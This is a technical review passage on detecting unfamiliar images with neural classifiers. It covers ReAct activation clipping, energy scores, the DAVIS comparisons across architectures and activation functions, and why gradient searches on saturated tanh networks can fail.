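Even if unfamiliar images weaken the signal overall, a few units in the penultimate layer may still respond very strongly. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found this pattern in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The units had similar average outputs on familiar images, but on photographs of plants from the iNaturalist collection, the averages varied greatly between units and some were very high.

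The penultimate vector can be shorter even when a few of its units have much higher outputs. If 512 units each output 0.45, the vector has length 10.2. If five units output 3 and the other 507 output 0.1, the length is only 7.1. Sun and colleagues and Kang and colleagues measured different quantities, so their results do not show whether both effects occur in the same network on the same images.

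ReAct replaces each output $h_j$ of the penultimate layer with $\min(h_j, c)$. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, this gives the layer a clipped ReLU without retraining. Sun and colleagues set $c$ to the 90th percentile of the activations on familiar images, because that percentile worked best in tests on detecting images of pure noise.

The main results use the energy score, $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which tends to be higher on familiar images. In the table, false acceptance is the average share, over four datasets, of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set, as usual, to accept 95% of familiar images.

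| Percentile | Clip $c$ | False acceptance | AUROC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | – | 58.4% | 0.862 | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 0.905 | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 0.924 | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 0.930 | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 0.895 | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 0.741 | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 0.576 | 1.2% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations already makes unfamiliar images much easier to detect, but a very low clipping threshold also removes information about familiar images. Clipping at the 90th percentile slightly reduces classification accuracy. A system can avoid this loss by using the clipped outputs to detect unfamiliar images and the original outputs to classify the rest. The 25.05% reduction in false acceptance rate reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, relative to the 56.5% rate of ODIN, an earlier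 detection method.

The confidence ceiling does not explain the improvement. The network has 2,048 penultimate units. Suppose half of them favour the leading class over a given rival and the output biases are equal. With $c = 1$, the ceiling formula would guarantee that confidence stays at or below 0.9 over 1,000 classes only if those units' weight differences averaged less than 0.009.

Clipping also lowered false acceptance much more with the energy score (from 58.4% to 31.4%) than with softmax confidence (from 67.0% to 58.3%). The two scores respond to different changes in the logits. For example, adding 10 to every logit raises the energy score by 10 but leaves softmax confidence unchanged.

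The theory that Sun and colleagues offer fits this difference. They model a familiar activation as a normal variable with negative values set to zero, and an unfamiliar one as a similar variable with a larger spread and a longer upper tail. With mean parameter $\mu$, spread $\sigma$ and no skew, clipping lowers the average activation by

$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - (c-\mu)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

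where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For $\mu = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the reduction is 0.04 with a spread of 0.5 and 0.20 with a spread of 1. Adding a moderate upward skew (−0.4 in their notation) to the wider distribution raises it to 0.48. Clipping therefore lowers unfamiliar activations more.

To extend this result to the logits, Sun and colleagues assume that each class's output weights have a positive sum. They note that adding a constant to all the weights can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities, although it does change the energy score. They show that the logits fall more on unfamiliar images, but not that the gaps between logits shrink, so their argument doesn't establish lower confidence.

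The ReAct paper suggests batch normalisation as a possible cause of the large activations, because the network normalises unfamiliar images with statistics from familiar ones. When the statistics were recomputed on a batch of iNaturalist images, the activations looked normal and the AUROC was 0.996, compared with 0.962 with ReAct's clipping and 0.900 with neither change. Recomputing the statistics requires a batch of images already known to be unfamiliar. Batch normalisation cannot be the only cause, since networks with group or weight normalisation also had irregular activations. Clipping reduced false acceptance from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation.

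### Where clipping fails

Later methods often rescale activations instead of clipping them. ASH removes the smaller ones and enlarges the rest, while SCALE enlarges all of them by a factor that depends on the image. CADRef (2025) compares an image's features with the average features of its predicted class.

In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on several architectures and proposed another. In most image networks, each output of the penultimate layer is the average of a feature's responses across the image. Their method uses the maximum response instead, or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, and passes the result to an existing detection method. The table shows false acceptance for networks trained on ImageNet, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. Swin-B is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network with several design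 choices borrowed from transformers.

| Detection method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.5% | 78.1% | 61.3% |
| Energy score | 59.1% | 50.3% | 78.5% |
| Energy score with clipping (ReAct) | 34.6% | 51.6% | 59.4% |
| ASH | 25.9% | 54.5% | 99.5% |
| SCALE | 24.8% | 49.0% | 97.6% |
| CADRef | 30.3% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Best combination with DAVIS | 22.8% | 39.4% | 37.2% |

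Clipping made detection of unfamiliar inputs slightly worse on ConvNeXt-B. On Swin-B it improved the energy score, but the result was barely better than plain softmax confidence. ASH and SCALE scored far below chance on Swin-B, with AUROCs of 0.165 and 0.285.

Hassan and colleagues attribute the failures to layer normalisation and activations such as GELU and SiLU (another name for Swish), but their results show that neither is enough to explain them. ConvNeXt-B has both, yet SCALE does not collapse on it. SCALE does collapse, with a false acceptance rate of 98.7%, on EfficientNet-B0, which uses batch normalisation and SiLU. These networks also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

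Clipping also helps less when unfamiliar images resemble the training classes. On three such test sets for ResNet-50, it reduced average false acceptance only from 87.3% to 82.8%. The best DAVIS combination reached 75.8%, so it still accepted about three in four unfamiliar images as familiar. AdaSCALE, from 2026, had a false acceptance rate 4.5 points lower than DAVIS on ResNet-50, but DAVIS did better on Swin-B.

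### Networks trained with different activations

Hassan and colleagues ran a more direct test by training the same architecture, an 18-layer ResNet, with different activation functions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the standard ResNet design, the activation follows each residual addition, so replacing every ReLU with tanh bounds the penultimate layer and gives the network a confidence ceiling. The table shows the average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images.

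| Activation | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Confidence, CIFAR-100 | Energy, CIFAR-10 | Energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.912 | 0.762 | 0.941 | 0.832 |
| SiLU | 0.931 | 0.738 | 0.958 | 0.806 |
| GELU | 0.927 | 0.768 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| Tanh | 0.929 | 0.738 | 0.955 | 0.813 |

With softmax confidence, tanh gave almost exactly the same results as SiLU, which is unbounded. Both were better than ReLU on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The bound does not seem to cause these differences from ReLU.

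Hassan and colleagues report results for nine existing detection methods with ReLU and three alternatives. On CIFAR-10, false acceptance was lower with the alternatives than with ReLU in 25 of 27 cases, which mostly contradicts their statement that existing methods do poorly without ReLU. The statement fits tanh on CIFAR-100 better, since eight of the nine methods did worse with it than with ReLU.

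Clipping helped the tanh networks less than the ReLU networks, whose outputs, unlike those of tanh, have no upper limit. On CIFAR-10 with the energy score, it lowered false acceptance from 26.0% to 25.6% for tanh and from 35.6% to 30.1% for ReLU. The best combination with DAVIS had a false acceptance rate of about 11% with either activation, so tanh did not remove the information DAVIS uses, even though it compresses the strongest responses.

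These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the activation function than those between ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but the table doesn't show how much the scores vary across repeated training runs. Pearce and colleagues report a standard error of 0.011 for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, even after averaging five runs. If each score from Hassan and colleagues comes from a single network, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

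Evidence from smaller problems is mixed. The tanh networks of Grefsrud and colleagues were less extreme than ReLU networks far from the data, but they gave much less uncertainty than the Gaussian process did on test points just outside the data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which compares activations in Bayesian networks, describes sigmoid and tanh as "the most persistently overconfident". Sigmoid gave realistic uncertainty when fitting a noisy sine curve but was overconfident when classifying two interlocking half-moons. Periodic activations often detected unfamiliar inputs well in low dimensions, but no activation was best on every task.

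### Why a failed search proves little

Average scores on benchmark images do not show whether there are other unfamiliar inputs on which the network is confident. Researchers often search for such inputs by following the gradient of the network's confidence, but saturating activations can make this search fail for numerical reasons.

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks whose units were strongly saturated. On handwritten digits, these networks resisted several gradient-based attacks, although they had not been trained on adversarial examples. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017), Brendel and Bethge argued that the attacks had failed because of limited numerical precision in the gradients. Once they stabilised the gradient computation, attacks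 succeeded efficiently.

For example, a tanh unit with a pre-activation of 10 has a slope of about $8 \times 10^{-9}$. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds its output $h$ to exactly 1, so software that computes the slope as $1 - h^2$ gets zero. The attack then has no direction in which to change the input, even if a somewhat larger change would reverse the prediction.

Searches for confident inputs far from the data can fail in the same way. Suppose that a two-class network uses the earlier unit $\tanh(x - 50)$, which switches far outside the training data, and has the logit gap

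$$4 + 4\tanh(x - 50).$$

The network's confidence is 0.5 on all the training data, where the gap is almost exactly zero, and about 0.9997 beyond $x = 53$. A gradient search that starts on the training data computes a slope of zero, so it never moves.

Evaluating the network at many distances and in many directions would find this region without using gradients. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, the limit in any chosen direction can also be calculated exactly from the signs of the pre-activations. When the network has many inputs, neither method can cover every direction, but saturated units do not stop either one from working in the directions it covers.
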